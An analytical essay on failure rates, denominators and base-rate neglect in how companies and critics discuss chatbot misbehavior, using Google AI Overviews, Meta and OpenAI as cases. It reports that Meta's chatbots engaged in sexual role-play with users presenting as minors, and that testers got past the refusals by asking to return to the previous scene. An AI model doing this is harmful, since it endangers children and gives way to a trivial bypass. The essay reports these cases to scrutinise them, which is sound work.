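# Base rates and the rare-edge-case defense of chatbot misbehavior

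## What does it mean to call a chatbot failure a rare edge case?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots sometimes give false, dangerous or strange answers. When such an answer becomes public, the maker often replies that the case was rare, that few people would ask that question, and that most users get a much better answer. Engineers use the term "edge case" for an unusual input at the margin of what a program's designers planned for, hence the name "rare-edge-case defense" for this reply. Here, a failure means any such answer that the maker or a critic counts as misbehavior.

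Companies are often right that a chatbot failure is rare. But the largest chatbots handle billions of messages a day, so even a very rare failure can happen thousands of times daily. Much therefore depends on what a company has counted before calling a failure rare, and on what it wants the public to conclude.

### Google's reply of May 2024

In mid-May 2024 Google turned on AI Overviews, which places a short machine-written summary above the usual search links, for all its users in the United States. Within days people were posting screenshots of bad summaries. One recommended stirring roughly an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stay in place. Morris (2024), in *Google’s AI search wants you to glue cheese to your pizza*, traced the advice, almost word for word, to what looked like an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another summary stated that geologists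 recommend eating one rock a day, according to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*. That idea came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. A third stated that President Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, earned a degree from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2005. The university had published a list of alumni who shared a president's name.

A Google spokesperson first responded without giving numbers, saying that the examples were "isolated" and came from "generally very uncommon queries", and that the "vast majority" of overviews were of high quality. On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published a longer reply on the company's blog. In it, Google conceded that some odd and inaccurate overviews had appeared and complained of a very large number of faked screenshots. The company wrote that "less than one in every 7 million" queries that had brought up an overview had led to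 a breach of its content policies, counting each unique query once. It added that some oddities and errors were inevitable with billions of queries coming in every day.

Google's reply about AI Overviews is the kind chatbot makers give, and Meta gave a similar one about its own chatbots in 2025. Google's reply has the advantage of including a number to analyze. Strictly speaking, AI Overviews are not a chatbot. Google stresses that the language model works together with its search ranking and shows only what top web results support.

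One in 7 million is a rate, that is, failures divided by opportunities to fail. The quantity underneath the line is the denominator, in this case unique queries that brought up an overview. A count is the absolute number of failures in some stated period. Anyone who knows the rate p and the number of opportunities N can multiply the two, and the product N × p is the expected count, the average number of failures which that rate implies. On a particular day the real number will land somewhat above or below it. For a billion unique queries, Google's figure gives

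1,000,000,000 × 1/7,000,000 ≈ 143 violating queries.

Google wrote "less than", so 143 is the maximum, and the true number could be 140 or 5. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* left those two words out of its summary, which made the maximum look like an estimate. A billion is a realistic quantity, since BTW Media put the feature's traffic during its year of testing at over a billion queries, although that total presumably includes repeats.

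Google counted an overview as a policy violation if it contained information that was potentially harmful, obscene or "otherwise violative". An answer can be wrong without being any of these, as the one about Andrew Jackson's degree presumably was. Google discusses the glue advice in another part of the post, as a case of "less-than-helpful advice" from a forum, and never makes clear whether it counted as a violation, so the published figure may leave out the most famous failure. The figure also doesn't measure ordinary error. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times that found the overviews accurate about 90% of the time, a result compatible with one policy violation in 7 million.

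The word "unique" also matters because, on the natural reading, a query that a thousand people type counts the same as a query that one person types. Google pointed out that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Many people surely asked it afterwards, if only to see the answer for themselves, and Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* includes a first-hand account of getting the advice to eat rocks. However many people asked, the question added one to the total number of queries and at most one to the number of failures.

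Counting unique queries rather than searches can distort the rate in either direction. Suppose that 7 million unique queries account for 70 million searches, and that one of those queries produces a violating answer every time. If that query is searched once, the rate per search is one in 70 million, which is lower than the published figure. If it is searched 7,000 times, the rate per search is one in 10,000. The rate per unique query is one in 7 million in both cases. Google also did not say how it looked for violations or how many overviews it examined, and its figure leaves out any violations it missed.

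### Three claims in one phrase

A company that calls a failure a rare edge case is usually asserting three things at once:

1. The rate is low.
2. The total harm is small.
3. The cause is chance or odd use, and not a fault in the system.

None of these claims follows from the others. A low failure rate over enough messages still produces many failures and, if the failures are serious, a lot of total harm. A system may also have a definite fault that rarely shows up because few people type the words that trigger it. So each claim needs its own evidence, and the Google case provides some on each.

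Calculating a failure rate requires counts of failures and opportunities for failure from the same body of traffic. Google's blog post gives a ratio of this kind, though it has limits. The spokesperson's earlier statement did not, but its phrase "very uncommon queries" is easy to misread as a failure rate. The phrase describes how often people ask a question, not how often the system gets it wrong when they do. It is quite possible that the overview on eating rocks was bad nearly every time, and that the failure was rare only because few people asked the question.

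Platformer also doubted that the queries were so unusual. It granted that cooking spaghetti with gasoline probably never came up in Google's internal tests, but it thought that asking about the religion of American presidents, or how to get cheese to stick to pizza, was a straightforward use of a search engine. The critics had no error rate of their own to offer. The BBC noted that nobody knew how many searches the feature had got right, because people are less likely to share correct answers, which are less funny.

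To show that total harm is small, a company needs to know how many failures occur, how bad each one is, and how many people act on it. A rate of one in 7 million doesn't measure severity, since an obscene joke and a lethal piece of medical advice would each count as one violation. In one post that Morris collected, a user complained that the feature recommended exactly what a person should not do after a rattlesnake bite. One such answer plausibly does more harm than a great many answers giving presidents impossible degrees. AOL's *How Google’s malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* made the related point that the embarrassing answers caused concern less because of their number than because of their nature, since the feature had relied on sources "that no human would endorse". Most people will laugh at glue on pizza, but they may trust a wrong answer about a drug dose when it comes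 from a search engine they have used for twenty years.

Some of the most alarming examples were fake. Google said it never showed the overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression that people had shared as screenshots. An estimate of harm that counted every viral screenshot as real would therefore be too high.

The defense looks weakest here in its claim about cause. Google blamed odd use, including nonsensical searches that seemed intended to produce errors, and "data voids", subjects on which the web holds little good material. Some of this is surely right. But in the same post, Google lists some of its more than a dozen technical improvements, including limits on satire and on forum posts as sources for advice. These changes addressed a repeatable weakness rather than bad luck, since the system treated jokes as information when they ranked well in search.

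Outside observers reached much the same diagnosis. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, called gullibility a fundamental trait of all large language models. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries*, argued that the design was flawed because it rests on a false assumption that Google's ranking favors accurate pages. In a post reproduced by The Journal (2024), the journalist Tom Warren wrote that the advice about rocks had also appeared in Google's ordinary featured snippets, the older boxes that show key information from a web page. If he is right, the problem came from the choice of source, not from an accident in the wording of one summary. Fortune (2024) reported that the glue advice was still appearing on 12 June, almost two weeks after the blog post.

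Odd use is an awkward excuse for this product's failures, because a company that invites unusual questions can hardly call them misuse. Pixel Envy observed that the selling point of such a feature is its ability to handle new or unpopular queries by combining what it finds across the web, and that its drawback is basically the same thing.

Chance plays some part in what a language model writes. The model produces its answer piece by piece. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the program typically draws one at random according to those probabilities. Most draws produce a likely word, but occasionally one produces an unlikely word, and because each later word depends on the words before it, a single unlikely word can make the whole answer worse. So a model may handle a prompt well 999 times and badly on the thousandth.

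The New York Post (2024) quoted Google as having seen examples "that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". An answer that a company can't reproduce may be forged, or it may be real but appear only occasionally because the system's output varies. The blogger limboy complains in *Google’s AI Problem Is Bigger Than You Think* that an AI Overview can change every time one runs the same search. If a bad answer turns up once in a thousand tries, somebody who repeats the prompt ten times will miss it about 99% of the time. 9to5Google reported that Google had stopped showing overviews on the pizza search that first produced the glue advice, so repeating that search could no longer show whether the answer was real.

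Randomness alone does not clear the system of fault either. The chatbot's answer is picked at random, but the model determines how likely each answer is, and its maker can change those probabilities through training and settings. Chance explains why one user got the bad answer and the next user did not, but not why the bad answer was as likely as it was.

### The scale of use

How much a low rate matters depends on the number of interactions, N, and there are reasonably good figures for the best-known chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed that number, and that about 330 million of the daily prompts came from the United States. According to TechSpot, daily messages grew from about 451 million in June 2024 to over 2.6 billion in June 2025.

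*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the study behind much of the public usage data, classified a representative sample of conversations. The data cover only consumer accounts, not business or education ones, and exclude people under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, according to United Nations University's summary of the research, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A wider count should therefore be higher, and in August 2025 Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users* cited a company figure of more than 3 billion messages a day.

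Since then OpenAI has published more about users than about messages. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from roughly 700 million in mid-2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives no daily total, but it shows that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. If the average weekly user still sent only as many messages as in mid-2025, the total would now be about 4.3 billion a day. That is a rough extrapolation, so 2.5 billion is the safer number to calculate with, though it is probably well below current use.

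Take, then, an imaginary kind of failure that occurs in one message out of a million. The expected count is

2,500,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,500 failures a day,

or one about every 35 seconds, and more than 900,000 in a year. The same product gets through 99.9999% of its messages without that failure, so its maker can truthfully call the thing rare. For the expected count to drop to a single failure a day, the rate would have to be one in 2.5 billion.

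## How many failures does a given rate produce, and counted per what?

An expected count of one failure a day is an average, so some days will have no failures and others will have two or three. The chance of at least one failure is a different number, and it is the one to use for judging whether a failure will happen at all. Neither number means much unless the denominator is clear, because rates per message, per conversation and per user can differ a thousandfold for the same product.

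### The expected count and the chance of at least one

A chatbot with modest traffic that handles N = 1,000,000 messages a day and fails at a rate of p = one in a million per message has an expected N × p = 1 failure a day.

To find the chance of at least one failure, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. A single message goes well with probability 1 − p. If messages fail independently, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, then two messages both go well with probability (1 − p)², and all N go well with probability (1 − p)^N. At least one failure happens in all the remaining cases:

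1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

For small p, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np), where e is the constant 2.718..., so the chance of at least one failure is approximately 1 − e^(−Np). This depends only on Np, the expected number of failures. If a chatbot averages one failure a day, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, whether it handles a million messages at a failure rate of one in a million or a billion at one in a billion. There are no failures on about 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, two on 18%, and three or more on 8%, which keeps the average at one.

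Even specialists can confuse the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring very low failure rates, uses this same example in a footnote. It correctly states that such a model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average, but the accompanying formula is for the chance of at least one harmful output, which the footnote approximates as Np, or 1. The actual chance is 63%. The approximation works when the expected count is far below 1. At an expected count of 0.01, for example, the chance is 0.00995. At an expected count of 2, the approximation would give a probability of 200%. The error doesn't affect the rest of the paper, because the footnote only explains why rare failures matter.

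For the largest chatbots, the number of failures matters more than the chance of at least one, because at least one is almost certain. At an expected count of 2,500 a day, the probability of a day without any failure is e^(−2,500), a decimal with more than a thousand zeros after the point. The chance of at least one is still useful for a single user, a small product, or a failure so serious that one is too many.

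OpenAI (2025) reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If each message is one opportunity to fail, the expected numbers of failures per day are as follows.

| Rate per message | Expected failures per day | Average time between failures | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.35 seconds | 91 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 | 3.5 seconds | 9.1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,500 | 35 seconds | 910,000 |
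| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 6 minutes | 91,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 25 | 58 minutes | 9,100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.5 | 10 hours | 910 |

Even at a rate of one in a billion, at least one failure would occur on about 92% of days. Doubling the number of messages doubles the number of failures at every rate. The table applies only to rates per message, so it can't be used for Google's one in 7 million, which is a rate per unique query.

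Whether failures are independent affects the chance of seeing at least one, but not the expected number. Suppose failures on the million-message chatbot come in bursts of 100, perhaps because a hundred people see a popular screenshot and try the same prompt. One burst every 100 days still averages one failure a day, but the chance of seeing any failure on a given day is about 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent.

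### Per message, per conversation, per user

A person who uses a chatbot cares less about the product's daily total than about their own risk. To get from one to the other, one needs to know how many messages a person sends. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 700 million weekly users for the period of the 2.5 billion messages a day, which makes

2,500,000,000 × 7 / 700,000,000 = 25 messages per user per week.

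Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, cites an OpenAI total of 18 billion messages a week for the same number of users, which comes to nearly 26. Someone who keeps up 25 a week all year sends 1,300 messages. With a failure rate of one in a million per message, that person's chance of at least one failure in the year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,300 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This failure affects one message in a million, which amounts to 2,500 failures a day. It reaches about one regular user in 40,000 over a week and one in 770 over a year. A company could truthfully cite the per-message rate, and a critic could just as truthfully cite the daily count or the yearly share of users.

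When the risk is this small, multiplying the rate per message by the number of messages each user sends gives roughly the share of users affected, and dividing converts back. If a company reports only that 0.13% of users encountered a failure last year, the rate per message could be one in a million, if they sent 1,300 messages each, or one in 100,000, if they sent 130. We can't tell which without the number of messages per user. This problem arises with OpenAI's figures on mental-health emergencies, which include shares of weekly users.

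Message and user counts also have to come from the same period. Dividing the 2025 message total by the billion weekly users that OpenAI reached in July 2026 would wrongly give fewer than 18 messages per user per week. CTV News also reported that the billion covers all of OpenAI's AI products, including its programming tool Codex, and not just ChatGPT.

At a given failure rate per message, people who send more messages face a higher risk. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots over time, found that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each. It did not find the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but that data included few very active users and distinguished people only roughly, by a scrambled form of their internet address. Where the pattern holds, the differences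 multiply. A person who logs on one day a week and has two conversations of three messages each sends 6 messages a week. A person who logs on six days a week and has four such conversations a day, each with six messages, sends 144. At one failure per million messages, the first person's yearly risk is about 0.03% and the second's is about 0.75%.

The share of all users affected would still be near 0.13%, because at such low risks the heavy and light users average out, but that figure is a poor guide to any particular person's risk. It also changes with how much people use the chatbot. If users' messages grow by half in the six months after they sign up, as OpenAI found, their risk per day also grows by half, even though the model has not become any worse.

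Many researchers count conversations instead of messages or users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use might weaken people's own judgment, found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper calculates that this rate would produce about 76,000 such conversations daily. Applying the same rate to 2.5 billion messages would give 1.9 million, which would be correct only if every conversation consisted of a single message.

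The same study shows how much an overall rate depends on what people use a chatbot for. Software development made up around 40% of the interactions and carried minimal risk, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the harms studied. That category is broader than the one behind the 0.076%, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. An overall rate is an average over topics, weighted by each topic's share of the traffic. If programmers doubled their use of the chatbot, the overall rate would fall, but the risk to a person asking for marriage advice would stay the same.

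### When failures cluster

Converting a failure rate per message or conversation into a share of users gives the wrong answer when failures fall repeatedly on the same people. If 100,000 users hold ten conversations each, and 0.5% of those million conversations contain a failure, there are 5,000 failures. If the failures occur at random, about 4.9% of users (1 − 0.995^10) meet at least one. But if 1% of users meet the failure in half of their conversations and everyone else never does, the rate per conversation is still 0.5%, and the same 5,000 failures reach only about 1,000 people, with an average of five each. A conversion that assumes random failures would make the number of people affected nearly five times too large and miss how badly they are affected.

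There is good evidence that at least one kind of chatbot use looks more like the second case. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to search the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. For most users, most of these cues appeared in under 1% of conversations. In the top tenth of users they appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

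An emotional cue isn't itself a failure, and this was a group of unusually heavy users. But a failure that arises mainly in emotional conversations, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to depend on it, would presumably affect the same few people.

Failures can also cluster within a conversation, because a language model works from the conversation so far. After one bad answer in a role-play, the next is more likely to be bad too. Forty bad answers in one long conversation are forty failures if the denominator is messages, but only one if it is conversations or users. Both counts are valid, but counting messages gives a better idea of how much bad material the chatbot produced, while counting conversations or users gives a better idea of how many separate occasions there were.

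When failures are counted per conversation, long conversations are more likely to be flagged because they contain more messages. Phang and colleagues' basic rule was to flag a conversation if any message in it triggered the classifier, and they warn that this can produce false alarms in long conversations. If its mistakes are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags one message in a thousand will wrongly flag about 0.5% of five-message conversations and 18% of two-hundred-message ones. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and for the ChatGPT traffic they had the classifier read each conversation as a whole. For the project's 28-day trial with 981 people, Phang and colleagues counted per conversation while a companion paper counted per message, so the two papers' rates differ partly for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

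Test results often follow a similar any-failure rule. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) scored 18 chatbots against a list of criteria in scenarios about teenagers' mental health, each with several branches. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed it in any branch. The failure rate was 43.3%, and it fell to 24.9% when the researchers added a prompt that made the chatbot aware it was dealing with a teenager. If the branches are independent, a chatbot that fails a criterion in one branch out of ten would fail it in 34% of four-branch scenarios. The rule is sensible for a safety test, which is meant to find weaknesses. But the denominator is criteria in scenarios that researchers chose for their difficulty, so multiplying 24.9% by the number of ordinary messages in a day would not give a meaningful count of failures.

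### Meta's 0.02%

Meta published a very different kind of rate for teenagers. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* described hundreds of conversations the newspaper held over several months to test the chatbots in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Some of the conversations came from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Both Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and chatbots built by users engaged in sexual role-play with people who said they were minors. The chatbots often refused at first, but the testers could regularly get past this by asking to go back to the previous scene.

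A Meta spokesman replied that the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Meta also stated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over 30 days through Meta AI and AI Studio, its tool for building chatbots, according to *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (Gülen, 2025). People of Color in Tech (2025) describes the figure as an approximation.

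So the numerator is responses with sexual content and the denominator is all responses to under-18s on those two services. As a fraction, 0.02% is 0.0002, or one response in 5,000. For a teenager who gets 50 responses a day, that is

5,000 / 50 = 100 days

between sexual responses on average, if they fell evenly on everyone. The chance that such a teenager would get at least one within Meta's 30 days is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,500, or about 26%. For a teenager who gets only 50 responses in the whole month, it is about 1%.

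The failures almost certainly did not fall evenly across users. A teenager who asks for help with algebra is unlikely to get any, while one who starts a romantic role-play may get dozens in an evening. The 26% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of heavy users affected, and those who were affected probably saw failures more often than once every 100 days.

The coverage of Meta's statement doesn't give the total number of responses, so nobody outside the company can work out how many were sexual. If a million teenagers got ten responses a day, the 30 days would contain 300 million responses, 60,000 of them sexual. With ten million teenagers, there would be 600,000 sexual responses. A parent or regulator would also want to know whether 60,000 sexual responses came from 60,000 conversations with one each or 2,000 conversations with thirty each.

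Meta's definition of sexual content is also unclear. It may have counted factual answers about contraception, which would make 0.02% too high as a measure of misbehavior. Or it may have left out romantic scenes that stop at kissing, in which case many people would call the figure too low. "Under 18" presumably refers to the age on the account, so a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult would appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

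The meaning of the 0.02% also depends on when the 30 days fell. After the newspaper shared its findings, Meta gave accounts registered to teenagers a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing. The figure describes the product the newspaper tested if the 30 days came before that change, and a partly repaired one if they came after.

One response in 5,000 is a low rate, but those responses were real, so "hypothetical" is an odd word for the use that produced them. Meta may have meant only the more elaborate scenarios in the tests. Even so, The Wall Street Journal quoted an internal note in which an employee wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even when told that the user was 13. That hardly fits the spokesman's description of people who spend hours manipulating the product. People familiar with the work also told the newspaper that companionship,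 often with romantic overtones, was the main way people used Meta's AI characters.

Part of the disagreement is about denominators. Meta divided by everything teenagers received, including homework help and small talk. The newspaper was asking what happens once a minor steers the conversation toward sex, so the relevant denominator is the number of such attempts. A chatbot could go along with most of them and still have an overall rate of 0.02% if few teenagers tried. The newspaper's tests don't establish a rate for such attempts either, because it didn't publish how many of its hundreds of conversations went wrong, but they are strong evidence that the rate was not negligible.

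*Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things* (Nusca, 2025) noted that Meta had criticized the test without denying the behavior. Meta nevertheless blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play through Meta AI, and it sharply restricted explicit audio conversations in licensed celebrity voices. The newspaper's last tests before publication found that Meta AI still often allowed such role-play with users who said they were underage. In August, after further criticism, Meta announced that its chatbots would no longer engage teenagers in any romantic or sexual conversation. A spokesperson admitted then that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

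### OpenAI's figure for political bias

OpenAI was more open about its method when it published a rate for political bias in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) puts the share of ChatGPT's responses with signs of such bias at under 0.01%. The estimate comes from a representative sample of production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a released model. A grader, in this case another OpenAI language model, scored the responses for five things:

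- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing a political question without good reason

The denominator is all responses, whatever their subject. At 2.5 billion messages a day, with one response to each, the figure allows for up to

2,500,000,000 × 0.0001 = 250,000 biased responses a day.

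This ceiling is rough because the company left behavior tied to web search out of its evaluation, so some of the 2.5 billion messages fall outside what it measured. At the ceiling, a user who sends 1,300 messages a year would have about a 12% chance of getting at least one biased response, again assuming biased responses were spread evenly.

They can't fall evenly, because most messages offer no occasion for political bias. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula counts toward the denominator and has practically no chance of ending up in the numerator. OpenAI acknowledges this when it attributes the low rate both to the rarity of politically slanted queries and to the model's robustness. It does not publish how much each contributes. The overall rate is a product of two others:

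share of messages that are political × rate of bias among those messages.

Zu provides a rough value for the first. He found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. If 3.9% of ChatGPT's responses were political and all the bias occurred there, OpenAI's ceiling would be 0.01% / 3.9% ≈ 0.26% of political responses, or about one in 390. That would still be a good result, though less striking than one in 10,000.

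The true share of political responses could well be lower. Zu counted conversations, and a long conversation with one political question may be mostly about other things. He also warns that the three collections are not representative samples of AI users. His definition of politics is broad and includes requests such as drafting a complaint to a public agency, where bias is unlikely to appear. Emotionally charged political questions must be much rarer than 3.9%. OpenAI's figure is compatible with biased answers to as many as 10% of them if they make up one message in 1,000, and to nearly all of them if they make up one in 10,000.

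OpenAI did not give its sample size, so readers can't tell how precisely it could measure so low a rate. It also did not give the score at which a response counts as showing "signs" of bias. The grader scores responses from 0 to 1, and OpenAI notes that even the reference answers, which it wrote as models of objectivity, do not score zero. The cutoff must therefore be above zero, because otherwise ordinary answers to political questions would count as biased and the total would pass 0.01%. The choice of cutoff could change the rate a great deal.

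The company did publish results for political questions, from a separate test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially strongly worded liberal prompts. The worst average scores for two older models were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores measure how biased an answer is, so an average of 0.1 does not mean that one political answer in ten was biased. It could come from slight bias in every answer or from severe bias in a few.

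## What do critics get wrong when they leave out the denominator?

A company that publishes a failure rate has used some denominator, but its critics more often start from an example, such as a screenshot, a lawsuit or a transcript from a reporter's test. Even a genuine and appalling example may be almost no evidence of how often the product fails, because a product with billions of uses will produce such examples at nearly any failure rate.

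### Why there is always another example

In 1989 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller named this idea the law of truly large numbers: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people should have 250 a day and close to 100,000 a year.

*Coincidences* (Singal, 2004) quotes the example of a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The New York Times put her on its front page and gave the odds as 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that a person who buys one ticket in each of exactly two lotteries wins both. But nobody had picked this woman out beforehand, so the relevant chance is that somebody wins twice among the millions of Americans who buy tickets repeatedly. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated that this was more likely than not within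 seven years. People can make the same mistake with a shocking screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The odds against that answer appearing on that person's phone may be a billion to one, but at 2.5 billion messages a day it will appear on somebody's phone two or three times daily.

A similar rule is called Littlewood's law, after the Cambridge mathematician John Littlewood. *Origin of ‘Littlewood’s Law of Miracles’* reports finding no trace of it in Littlewood's writings and attributes it to a 2004 book review by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson defined a miracle as an event of special importance with a probability of one in a million. Someone who is alert for eight hours a day and notices one event per second takes in about 30,000 events a day, or roughly a million a month. That person should expect about one miracle a month, whereas ChatGPT handles a million messages in 35 seconds.

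The same essay speculates that one miracle a month sounds right because a miracle every hour would soon bore people, and one every ten years would leave magazines with nothing to print. With more events to choose from, the press can be more selective, and the threshold for a good story may now be closer to one in a billion. If so, the number of chatbot horror stories published depends a good deal on how many of them readers want, and the failure rate could fall a long way before the press ran out of them.

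Adding more examples does little to show how common a problem is. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, opens with a long list of real cardiologists accused or convicted of fraud, sexual harassment or hiring a hitman. Alexander then says he chose the profession more or less at random. He borrows the term "Chinese robber fallacy" from the writer Alyssa Vance, who uses it for attacking one group over a problem that other groups have just as much. There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, there are a million true stories. Someone could tell all of them without showing whether Chinese people rob more than anyone else.

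Alexander also asks his readers how many police officers the United States has. A given number of stories about police brutality implies a much lower rate if there are 500,000 officers, or ten million, than if there are 100,000. Yet people form firm opinions about the problem without knowing even roughly how many officers there are.

Leaving out the denominator also distorts comparisons between chatbots. Suppose a large chatbot handles 2.5 billion messages a day and fails once in 10 million, while a small one handles 25 million and fails once in a million. The large one produces 250 failures a day and the small one 25, so the safer product generates ten times as many bad stories.

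Leaving out the denominator also makes trends misleading. ChatGPT's daily messages grew nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. If the failure rate had halved in that time, failures would still have almost tripled, and a reader of the news would have concluded that the chatbot was getting worse. Slate Star Codex describes a similar case from 2015, when 58% of likely American voters told a pollster that there was a war on police, even though that year was on course to be one of the safest for officers since 1887.

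### Denominator neglect in experiments

Psychologists call this habit denominator neglect, or ratio bias, in which people focus on the number of cases and give too little weight to the total those cases came from. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, offered people a dollar each time they drew a red jelly bean and let them choose the bowl. One bowl held ten beans, one of them red. The other held a hundred, fewer than ten of them red, so it had more red beans but worse odds. When the large bowl had nine red beans, 61% preferred it, and when it had seven, 40% still did. Participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

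In another version, players lost a dollar if they drew a red bean, which is closer to a chatbot failure. Denes-Raj and Epstein found a similar but weaker effect in that version.

Some of those choices may have been careless. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, tested this by making the large container the better choice half the time. About 170 students each played 300 rounds on a computer, choosing between an urn of ten marbles and an urn of a hundred. They picked the better urn 75.5% of the time when it was the large one, but only 59% of the time when it was the small one. So about a quarter of choices were wrong even when the bias toward the large urn favored the right answer, and the error rate was 16 or 17 percentage points higher when it favored the wrong one. Paying students for each red marble improved their choices overall but did not reduce the bias.

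People neglect time periods too. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, had 48 students rate eleven causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25 in two sessions a week apart, once with deaths per day and once with the equivalent deaths per year. On average, the students rated all eleven causes higher when they saw yearly figures, such as "36,500 people die from cancer every year" instead of 100 a day. The difference was small (14.5 against 13.2 on average), and 18 of the 48 students tended to rate the daily figures higher. Still, a critic will probably alarm people more by citing 910,000 failures a year than 2,500 a day.

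Bonner and Newell also describe a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi. People rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first.

Google's "one in 7 million" might sound more reassuring as a percentage. In experiments reported in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people judged the same risk to be largest when it was written as "1 in x" and smallest when it was written as a percentage. The difference may shrink for very small risks, according to the paper, and the smallest risk in that comparison was 0.1%.

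Participants in these experiments gave the denominator too little weight even though they could see it, and readers of a story about a chatbot often aren't given one. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* criticizes the same omission on a British health service page, which states that breast screening saves around 1,300 lives a year but not what proportion of screened women benefit. The paper accepts that a count alone can suit a policymaker comparing programs. A count alone is of little use to a woman deciding whether to go for screening or a person deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

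### When one example is evidence

Suppose one person thinks a chatbot fails in one message in 10,000, and another thinks it fails in one in 100 million. Then somebody posts a genuine screenshot of a failure. How much the screenshot should change their minds depends on how likely such a screenshot was under each rate. Statisticians call the ratio of those two probabilities the likelihood ratio.

If the screenshot came from a day's 2.5 billion messages, even the lower rate implies about 25 failures, so at least one was practically certain at either rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the screenshot gives neither person a reason to change their mind.

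Now suppose that testers ran 10,000 prompts and saw at least one failure. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63% at the higher rate, and

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01% at the lower one.

The failure is about 6,300 times more likely if the higher rate is true than if the lower one is. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so someone who had thought the lower rate a thousand times more probable should now think the higher rate about six times more probable.

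The strength of the evidence depends on how many messages people searched to find the failure:

| Messages searched | Chance of a failure at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 100 million | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.000025% | about 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 6,300 |
| 1 million | practically 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 million | practically 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 2.5 billion | practically 100% | practically 100% | 1 |

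An average user sends twenty-five messages a week, so someone who encounters a failure in a week of their own ordinary use has strong evidence that the failure rate is not tiny. The thousands of strangers who see the screenshot have almost no such evidence, because it came from a much larger pool of messages sent by many users. If this user had not encountered a failure, they would have seen another user's screenshot.

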